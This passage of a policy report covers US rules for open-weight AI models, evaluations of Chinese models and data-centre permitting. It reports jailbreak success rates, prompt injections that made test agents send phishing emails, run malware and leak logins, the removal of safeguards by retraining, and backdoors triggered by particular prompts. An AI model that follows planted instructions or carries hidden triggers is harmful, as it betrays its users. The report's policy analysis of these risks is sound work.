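The bill's tests were also better suited to closed models. The tests had to match real "jailbreaking" techniques, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. But someone who has the weights can retrain the model instead, as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. The department could have retrained models using the weights it collected, but the bill did not require it to.

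### The firm that alters the model

Now suppose a startup downloads the model, retrains it on 100 million tokens of legal documents and sells the result to law firms. The retraining takes

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 operations,

which is one part in 400,000 of the original training. At $2 an hour for a chip running at 40 percent of capacity, the startup pays about $420.

S. 2938 would probably have covered the startup too. Its definition of a developer included anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, and the retrained model would still have taken more than 10^26 operations to train in total. The bill did not define "substantially". The startup's change takes very little computing power, but a change that small could also remove a model's refusals, which an official might well consider substantial. The startup would have had to guess whether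 it was covered, and a wrong guess could have brought a fine of at least $1 million a day.

It might also have been unable to comply, because the department could have asked for the original training data, which the first company may never have shared. The bill had no exemption for small firms or universities. Academics who altered the model only for study might not have been covered, because their work was not commercial, but publishing the altered version would have made that less certain. An official could even have argued that a hospital "owns" the copy on its computers.

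The clause sensibly aimed to stop a company from publishing a model with safeguards and leaving a partner to remove them. However, criminals who retrain a model in private would not register with the Energy Department, so the burden would have fallen mostly on honest firms. A narrower clause could have covered only people who remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities and then distribute the result.

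### Four ways to write the rule

The table compares four designs, which lawmakers can combine.

| Design | Who bears the duty | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent | Effect on small developers and academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt open weights | Developers of closed models | Unlicensed export of closed weights | Misuse of published models | No burden |
| Apply one standard to all releases | The original developer | A release with no public account of its risks | Misuse of downloaded copies | Little burden if they train below the threshold |
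| Test before release only | The original developer | Publication of a model that fails, if officials can block it | Dangers that emerge later | Free to alter published models, but may wait longer for them |
| Count later training | A developer whose total passes the threshold | Splitting one company's training into stages to avoid the law | Cheap retraining that removes safeguards | Little burden unless they do very large amounts of training |

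#### Exempting open weights

Five days before Trump took office, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a rule on the spread of AI abroad, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with compliance due from 15 May 2025. The threshold was 10^26 operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. The rule did not control weights freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

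The Bureau said the exemption followed its general practice and cited NTIA's 2024 study, which had found too little evidence to restrict open models. But the Bureau justified its control on closed weights by warning that thieves could copy them and instantly send them anywhere in the world. Publishing a model's weights also lets people copy them and send them anywhere, so the exemption made sense only while open models were less dangerous than the closed models the rule protected.

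The rule partly allowed for this. A company had to compare its closed model with published open-weight models to work out whether it needed a licence, according to the National Law Review. Guarding a model achieves little if a rival can download an equally good one. But the comparison also meant that one very strong open release could weaken the case for controlling closed models.

#### One standard for all releases

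Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier models, on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers downloads as well as hosted services.

The developer must publish a report on the model before or when it deploys the model. All frontier developers must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part.

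SB 53 makes some allowance for openness. Large developers must explain how they protect "unreleased" weights, so the security duty does not prevent them from publishing weights. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can give a university an early copy for that purpose without first publishing a report. S. 2938 had no such exception.

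SB 53 also limits the argument that a model adds little risk because the public can already get the same dangerous information. The law disregards such information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a release by pointing out that an earlier open model already provides it.

Reporting incidents is harder when the weights are public. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A company that hosts its model can look for incidents in its own records, but one that published the weights may never learn of them. The law also does not specify whether a model still counts as the original developer's for incident reporting after someone else retrains it.

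The bigger weakness is that developers can publish the risk report at the same time as the weights. If critics find a serious problem in the report, the company can still change a closed model, but with an open model it is too late. Requiring developers to publish the report 30 days before the weights would fix this without burdening them much.

#### Testing before release only

If S. 2938 had left out the words "owns" and "substantially modifies", it would have been close to this design. The duty would have fallen on the company with the most money and knowledge, at the last point when anyone could stop the release. Startups and academics could have altered the published model freely.

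The tests would have to include retraining the model, since attackers will try it. Even then, testers can use only the methods and data that exist at the time. A model that passes in January may become dangerous in June if someone combines it with better tools.

A staged release would help. The company could offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, watch for misuse, and then publish the weights. Academics who need the weights would have to wait, but for the most capable models the delay is probably worth it.

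#### Counting later training

SB 53 adds up the computing power used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this cumulative compute. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Without this provision, a company could avoid the law by keeping each stage below the threshold.

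The result is less clear if two companies do the work. Suppose one publishes a model after training it with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 3 × 10^25. The finished model is over the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and neither company has. On a plain reading, neither would have any duties, though a court might disagree.

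According to the California State Assembly, a version of SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. On the assumptions above, that would cost about $42 million, so the startup that spent $420 on retraining would have fallen below the threshold, as would someone who spent $420 on removing a model's refusals. No compute threshold can separate the two, because they use the same amount of computing power.

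### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 has no exemption for open weights. It became H.R. 9925 and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its definition of "deploy" is nearly the same as California's and also counts later fine-tuning.

The most useful provision for open models in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is in its definition of "substantial modification", which lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a closed model for a year could not simply rely on its old report when it published the weights. The provision correctly treats publication as a new risk even if the model has not changed. As in California, however, the company could publish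 the new report on the same day as the weights.

The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency powers to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals possible. An order issued before the weights were published could keep them private. A later order could make the developer stop distributing them, but it would not apply to people who already had copies.

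The duties depend on the developer's size. A published safety plan and annual audits would be compulsory only for companies that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A startup that spent $300 million and published a model above 10^26 operations would only have to produce the basic report and report serious incidents. This keeps costs down for new competitors, but a developer's small size doesn't make its published model any safer. Congress could require an audit whenever anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model.

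An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was more lenient to small companies. It counted a company as a frontier developer only if its annual revenue exceeded $50 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the state laws had no such minimum for their basic duties. The July bill dropped the revenue minimum.

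The July bill is also unclear about marginal risk. It counts a model's help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that an earlier open model had already made the same help available. But the bill repeats California's wording about sources other than foundation models, which suggests that help from an earlier model would not count as publicly available.

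### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source developers cannot supervise everyone who downloads a model, and they argue that the law should punish the person who misuses it instead of holding the developer responsible. This is a good argument against a duty to monitor or shut down every copy, but a poor one against testing, because the developer alone decides whether to publish and can foresee that some users will remove the safeguards. SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

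Critics also worry that only large companies could afford to comply. But a training run that reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, so the threshold alone exempts almost every university and startup. The objection is much stronger against S. 2938, which could have applied to anyone who made a cheap change to a covered model.

Not knowing whether a law applies to them can deter developers as much as the cost of complying with it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider the views of the open-source community and whether people can tell, before they start training or deploying a model, that the law will apply to them.

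Some open-source advocates see releasing weights as a form of scientific publishing that should not need official approval. Requiring a public risk report largely meets this objection because the developer still decides when to publish. Requiring a licence gives officials a say in that decision, so its supporters need stronger evidence of danger.

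## What should be done about Chinese open-weight models?

Congress can put conditions on an American company that publishes a model's weights, but it has little power over a Chinese company that does the same. Once Alibaba or DeepSeek publishes a model, an American firm can download it, adapt it and build products on it. The White House's reasons for supporting open models apply here too, since the firm saves money, keeps its data on its own computers and does not depend on a supplier of closed models.

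The AI Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, contains both sides of this dilemma in adjacent passages. The first directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. The second calls for officials to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, without limiting this to American models. In 2025 the administration was therefore promoting open models while warning people about Chinese ones, which included many of the best.

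### Data, hidden behaviour and dependence

Brad Smith of Microsoft pointed out to senators that DeepSeek's app and its downloadable model carry different risks. Anyone who types into the app sends that text to a Chinese company. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, reported that the app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government has designated a Chinese military company.

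If an American firm runs a downloaded Chinese model on US servers, its customers' messages do not go to the model's developer. Two House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Running the model at home does not change what its developer trained into it. The model may avoid certain subjects or repeat Beijing's account of them. In theory it could also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. For example, a coding model might write secure software for most users but insert a flaw when the prompt names a defence contractor. A firm can retrain a model to answer questions it used to avoid, but it cannot easily confirm that retraining has removed any undetected backdoor.

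Commercial dependence would be a problem even if the model were honest and secure, because the firm would still rely on the developer for future versions. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reported that new Chinese licences required some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also said Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

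### What Congress proposed in 2025

Most proposals in 2025 concerned the government's own use of DeepSeek. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. Rosen, the Nevada Democrat, wanted to put similar limits into law and extend them to contractors. In the House, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, backed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. He was still seeking more support from both parties in October, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

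| Measure | What it would restrict | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| NASA and Navy instructions | Use of DeepSeek | Their own staff |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | DeepSeek on government devices | Federal users |
| Rosen's contractor bill | Use of DeepSeek | Federal contractors |
| House China committee's April report | Exports to China, through tighter controls | American exporters |

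None of these measures would have stopped a private company with no federal contracts from using a Chinese model. The device ban best addressed the risk from the app, since an official's phone may hold sensitive information. It was less suited to models built into a supplier's software, where the official may never see the name DeepSeek. Rosen's contractor bill came closer to addressing that problem. But a law that names one developer soon goes out of date, and by 2026 Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had all published strong models.

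The House China committee's broader report of April 2025 covered the flow of data and the censorship, and also found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had built its model through unlawful distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to give it some of the same abilities at much lower cost. The committee also reported that DeepSeek appeared to use advanced Nvidia chips, including tens of thousands that were by then restricted from export to China. It recommended tightening export controls, acting on the risks from Chinese models, and preparing for a strategic surprise in AI.

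American security agencies later made the distillation charge more firmly and against more companies. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Distillation is a good reason to close fraudulent accounts and punish the firms responsible. It also helps explain why Chinese developers can charge so little, because copying makes development faster and cheaper. But distillation does not make a model more dangerous to an American company that downloads it, so it is a weak argument for banning the model's use on security grounds.

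### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI had a mandate to assess foreign models, and it published its first large evaluation of them on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, to compare DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The results apply to DeepSeek's models and not its app, because the testers ran the weights on their own machines, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

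The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 tests and cost 35 percent less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked on. An agent sorting someone's email might, for instance, open a message telling it to forward the owner's password. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than frontier American models to follow these instructions. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

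When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In an earlier Cisco study, which CSIS cited, DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86 percent.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test had 190 political questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

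Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's evaluation does not support so broad a claim, because it covered only three models from one Chinese company. The cost finding depended on a single, cheap American model. Two of the headline results are ratios, which are hard to use without the underlying rates. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

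The jailbreak result matters most to businesses that offer chatbots to the public. It is less useful for judging the risk from criminals, who can retrain any open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, to stop refusing harmful requests.

There is also evidence that DeepSeek's censorship was shallow. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (March 2025) describes how a researcher, using no advanced jailbreak, got R1 to call Xi a dictator and say that China ran concentration camps in Xinjiang. One person's conversations cannot show how often this happens, and they are compatible with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek repeats party narratives more often than American models do. But they suggest that a firm could work around much of the censorship if it wanted to.

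### How later Chinese models compared

In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which showed that the model's censorship depended heavily on language. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English, and it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. An American firm serving English speakers would therefore see much less censorship than one serving Chinese speakers.

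By the following May, when CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cost advantage had shifted to the Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI used the developers' listed prices, so a company that ran the weights on its own chips would have had different costs.

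CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimated this with a method designed for school exams, in which each model has an ability score, each task has a difficulty score, and

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

CAISI estimates the scores by fitting them to the results of many models on many tasks. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a 460-point difference that means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. If V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

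DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were private. Government testing is useful in practice because few of the firms that download a model could check such a claim themselves.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek had. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried had hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. Not every Chinese model had the weakness found in 2025, so a ban based on it would have been hard to justify a year later.

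GLM-5.2's safeguards were less reassuring. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. For these tests, CAISI left on the extra filters that American developers put around their models, but ran GLM-5.2 directly from the downloaded weights. The results fairly represent what a company gets from a download, but are less fair as a comparison of the models themselves.

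Hacking ability also rose quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 flaws on average.

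Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in these findings, but CAISI, which has no product to sell, was also alarmed by the model's abilities.

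The House committees used the Anthropic result to argue that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. That is too strong as a general claim, because Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability still showed a gap of that size. The committees are right about building attacks, where GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview.

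### What American companies use

The House committees, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The committees studied Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) noted that the committees called the three companies illustrative, and found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed.

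Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

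Those examples show heavy use at particular firms, but not what share of American companies use Chinese models. Nobody has a good figure for that, because companies can download the models for free, so there are no purchases to count, and they can rename the models and build them into products they sell. Download counts are a poor substitute. CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January, but that figure was worldwide, and many people download a model only to try it.

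The companies chose Chinese models because these were cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The committees also found that no American open-weight model matched the price and performance that businesses wanted. The committees attributed the low prices to a deliberate strategy, citing state investment and subsidised computing in China, and a government instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

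The committees' main comparison was with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread among small American carriers despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The committees argued that AI models would be even harder to deal with, because a copy is more difficult to trace than a radio on a tower.

The analogy holds better for tracing models than for the cost of replacing them. Replacing a model requires no work on towers, and a company that has designed its software well can test a substitute alongside the old model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, part of a larger system, would take six months. That much work is a serious expense for one company, but the estimate does not support the prediction that removal would take years and cost taxpayers billions. Companies would also bear the cost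 unless Congress chose to compensate them.

### Should the government ban them?

The best argument for a general ban is that acting early is cheapest. If Chinese developers are selling below cost to gain customers and intend to raise prices later, each company that waits will have more software to replace. A ban would also create demand for American open models, which now compete with subsidised ones.

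But a general ban would be very hard to enforce, because the weights are already on many American computers and there are often no payments to trace. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as Chinese. If an American startup retrains Qwen on its own data and publishes the result under a new name, a narrow definition would let companies avoid the ban by using the startup's version, while a broad one would apply to companies that didn't know where their model came from.

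A ban on American use also wouldn't stop foreign attackers. The committees cited a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American company that stopped using DeepSeek would be no safer from that attacker, and might be less safe if the ban also kept its security staff from studying the model.

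A ban on government use is easier to defend. The government chooses its own suppliers, holds unusually sensitive data, and can pay more for an alternative. The committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This recommendation rightly goes beyond the 2025 device bills, because the larger danger to an agency is now a model hidden inside a product it buys.

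Officials cannot enforce such a rule unless they know which models their suppliers use, so the committees also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. Small suppliers would find this a nuisance, but it would be useful whatever Congress decided about China, because a hospital or bank also needs to know when a model it relies on has a newly discovered flaw. Any ban would need an exception for research, because CAISI itself downloads Chinese models to test them.

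### Evaluations and American alternatives

Publishing evaluations is the cheapest option, and it leaves the decision about whether to use a model to the people who know what they will use it for. A firm that wants to summarise support calls in English may reasonably care much more about whether attackers can hijack the model than about what it says about Taiwan in Chinese. Evaluations also help people in other countries, where an American ban would not apply.

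Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, doubts that companies would act on such warnings. He told Smalley that they would "ignore security and safety issues" to get a lower upfront cost. Some evidence supports his view, since companies kept adopting Chinese models after CAISI's 2025 report. But many were not using the DeepSeek models that the report criticised, so they did not necessarily ignore it.

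More fundamentally, test results go out of date quickly and cannot rule out a backdoor. CAISI's finding on DeepSeek's costs held for about seven months. Tests can find only the hidden triggers that testers think to try, so users doing sensitive work need safeguards besides a good test result. A hospital could, for example, prevent the model from connecting to the internet or changing patient records without a person's approval.

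Evaluations also need to come from a body that people trust to publish results that embarrass its own government. CAISI's reports on V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking are good signs, because neither supported the claim that American AI was better at everything. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support testing when the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, buys AI. The government would then have a direct use for the results even if private companies ignored them.

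Of these options, only subsidising American open models addresses why companies choose Chinese ones. The joint investigation looked at whether American strategy left firms to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees called for a national effort to build an alternative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to back low-cost American models.

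CAISI's download figures offer some evidence that companies would use American open models. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had about a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. gpt-oss therefore had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

The main difficulty with a subsidy is that the government would have to keep paying, because a model that is competitive in January may be out of date by the autumn. The government might also support companies that would have published their models anyway. Hedlin's plan to pay only for finished models would at least avoid paying for failed projects.

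A subsidy could also conflict with the aim of keeping dangerous abilities from attackers. An American open model that could replace GLM-5.3 in every task would presumably be as good at hacking, and criminals could download it too. Airbnb and DoorDash do not need a model that can hack to answer customers or sort support calls. The government could fund strong, cheap models for ordinary business work on the condition that they are tested before release for how easily someone could retrain them for attacks.

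## What did faster data-centre permitting change?

Training the largest AI models, open or closed, requires data centres that use as much electricity as a city. On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to get these data centres approved faster. The order eased the federal part of the process, especially for projects that take federal loans or grants. It could do little about the rest, because a data centre on private land depends mostly on its local government, its state and its power company. Congress later passed a bill changing permitting law, and Trump signed it on 3 December 2026.

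### Who has to approve a data centre

A developer building on private land normally starts with the city or county, whose zoning rules decide what it may build there. If the rules do not allow a data centre, the council can change them or refuse. The state's environmental agency usually issues the air permit, which is needed because data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts and some burn gas on site. States also control what the site discharges into rivers and, in many places, how much water it takes out. The power company must agree to supply the site, and may need to build new lines or a substation first.

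Federal agencies get involved when the government owns the land, helps pay for the project or has to issue a permit. Under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, for example, anyone who wants to fill in a federally protected wetland or stream needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Brad Smith of Microsoft complained to senators in May 2025 that this permit was slow.

Some projects need authorisations from several federal agencies and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), may also need approval from state or local governments. States issue many air and water permits under federal laws, so the federal government can change the standards for these permits even though it does not issue them.

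### How federal review works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before taking it. Leasing land and issuing a permit can both count. The duty applies to agencies, not builders, so a project that needs nothing from the federal government needs no NEPA review, however large it is. NEPA does not stop an agency from approving a project once it has properly studied the damage the project will do.

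The lightest form of review is a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that an agency has found do not normally have a significant environmental effect. The agency only has to check that nothing unusual about the project makes the exclusion inappropriate. If no exclusion fits and the agency does not know how serious the effects will be, it writes a short study called an environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it has to write a full environmental impact statement.

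A hearing memo from the House Natural Resources Committee (2024) describes how agencies usually produce a full statement. The agency announces the study, asks the public what it should cover, publishes a draft and takes comments for at least 45 days. It then publishes the final version, waits 30 days and issues its decision. Those two periods can total as little as 75 days, so when a review takes years, most of the time must go on studies, rewriting and waiting for other agencies. More staff could shorten much of that time without a change in the law. Opponents can sue over something a review left out, which gives agencies a reason to write more.

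FAST-41 is a separate programme, named after Title 41 of the FAST Act, a 2015 transport law. A federal council helps the agencies that must approve a large project work to a common timetable, and publishes their progress online. A "covered project" gets full coordination, while a "transparency project" mainly gets a published schedule. Both still need every permit and review, but public deadlines make it easier to see which agency is late.

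### What Executive Order 14318 changed

The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) applies to AI data centres that add more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity demand. A data centre that constantly draws 100 MW uses about as much electricity in a year as 80,000 American homes.

The order also has a financial test, $500 million in committed capital spending, which hardly matters for data centres. The order counts a centre as a data-centre project only if it exceeds 100 MW, and exceeding 100 MW is already enough to qualify. On a plain reading, a 90 MW centre that cost $2 billion would not qualify. The financial test matters more for the supply chain, which the order also covers. A chip factory or a gas pipeline for a data centre can qualify by costing enough. Both kinds of project can also qualify by protecting national security, or if the defence, interior, commerce or energy secretary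 designates them.

The order's list of power equipment includes gas turbines, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that operators can run when needed. *Watt's Next?*, a guide to the order by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the list leaves out wind and solar farms, although they would still benefit from new transmission lines. The omission conflicts with the aim of speed, since most new generating capacity was wind and solar, as senators from both parties had noted in May.

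The order gave agencies ten days to list existing NEPA categorical exclusions that could help these projects. They were then to work on new ones with the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, had recommended the same thing, and that agencies use each other's exclusions where they could. The order itself created no exclusions. An agency could probably justify one for a short power line beside an existing road, but it would find it much harder to argue that building a 500 MW complex on farmland normally has no significant environmental effect.

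The order's clearest legal change concerned federal money. It told the Commerce Department to start an initiative offering qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. It also told agencies to presume that financial aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control. Aid without that control is not a major federal action, so it needs no NEPA review.

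This presumption relied on an existing statute. Mondaq's *Top 10 Changes in the Debt Ceiling Deal's NEPA Reforms* explains that Congress first defined "major Federal action" in NEPA in that 2023 deal. Before then, only regulations had defined the term. The statute excludes financial aid over which an agency has too little control, and the White House set the 50 percent line as its own measure of control.

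The 50 percent rule also makes part of the order less useful. The order told the council that runs FAST-41 to move eligible data centres towards "covered project" status. But the statute's general route for large, complex projects is open only to those subject to NEPA (statute reproduced in House Natural Resources Committee, 2026), so a data centre that avoids NEPA review because its federal loan is small may be unable to get FAST-41's full coordination. The loss is minor because such a data centre would have fewer federal decisions to coordinate anyway.

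The order gave the Army 180 days to review whether data centres needed their own nationwide wetlands permit. The Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits in advance for a type of work, and a builder who meets the conditions does not have to wait for an individual permit. The Action Plan had gone further, calling for any new permit to cover sites the size of a modern AI data centre and to let builders start without notifying the Corps first.

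A permit like that would address the delay Smith described. But the Clean Water Act allows nationwide permits only for work whose environmental effects are minimal, individually and in total. A permit broad enough for the largest sites would be open to challenge in court. Without advance notice, the Corps also might not find out about a harmful project until the wetland had been destroyed.

The order also required agencies to hold a single endangered-species consultation on common construction work over the next ten years, so that wildlife officials would not have to consider the same digging and paving at every site. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency to change air, water and waste rules that affected these projects and to find polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse. Building on these sites does less damage to undeveloped land, though developers may have to deal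 with contamination first.

The Interior and Energy Departments were to offer developers sites on federal land, and the Defense Department was to lease suitable land on military bases through competitions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to build a 150 MW AI data centre on private land for $2 billion, and a federal agency plans to lend it $600 million, or 30 percent of the cost. The centre qualifies under the order because it exceeds 100 MW. Because the loan is less than half the cost, the agency presumes that it does not have to carry out a NEPA review before making the loan.

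The company must still meet the requirements of its county, state and power company. If it wants to fill a protected wetland, it still needs the Corps' permission, and an individual wetlands permit is a federal decision that can make NEPA apply again. The order's presumption applies only to NEPA. Agencies must separately consider endangered species and historic places when they fund a project, so the loan could still trigger those reviews.

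Opponents might also overturn the presumption. If the loan agreement let the agency approve the building's design and direct its construction, they could argue that the agency had substantial control even though it supplied only 30 percent of the money. A judge would apply the statute's test, which is based on control, and would not have to accept the White House's 50 percent threshold.

If the same data centre were built on federal land, the loan would still presumably be exempt, but the agency that owns the land would have to grant a lease, which the order's rule on financial aid does not cover. The agency would need to find a categorical exclusion that fits or carry out a NEPA review.

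| Approval or review | Private land, 30 percent loan | Federal land, same loan |
|---|---|---|
| Local zoning | Needed | May not apply, depending on the land's legal status |
| State air permit | Needed | Normally needed |
| Agreement with the power company | Needed for grid power | Needed for grid power |
| NEPA review of the loan | Presumed unnecessary | Presumed unnecessary |
| NEPA review of the lease | No federal lease | Needed unless an exclusion fits |
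| Wetlands permit | Needed if the work fills protected wetlands | Needed if the work fills protected wetlands |
| Endangered species and historic places | Possible because of the loan | Possible because of the loan and lease |

Building on federal land triggers a federal review that the company could have avoided on private land. But the landowner wants the project, and the company may avoid a hostile county council. Because the project is then subject to NEPA, the company can also seek full coordination under FAST-41. Whether this is faster depends on the site. A company with a willing county and a good power supply would usually have little reason to move to federal land.

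### The conditions in Biden's order

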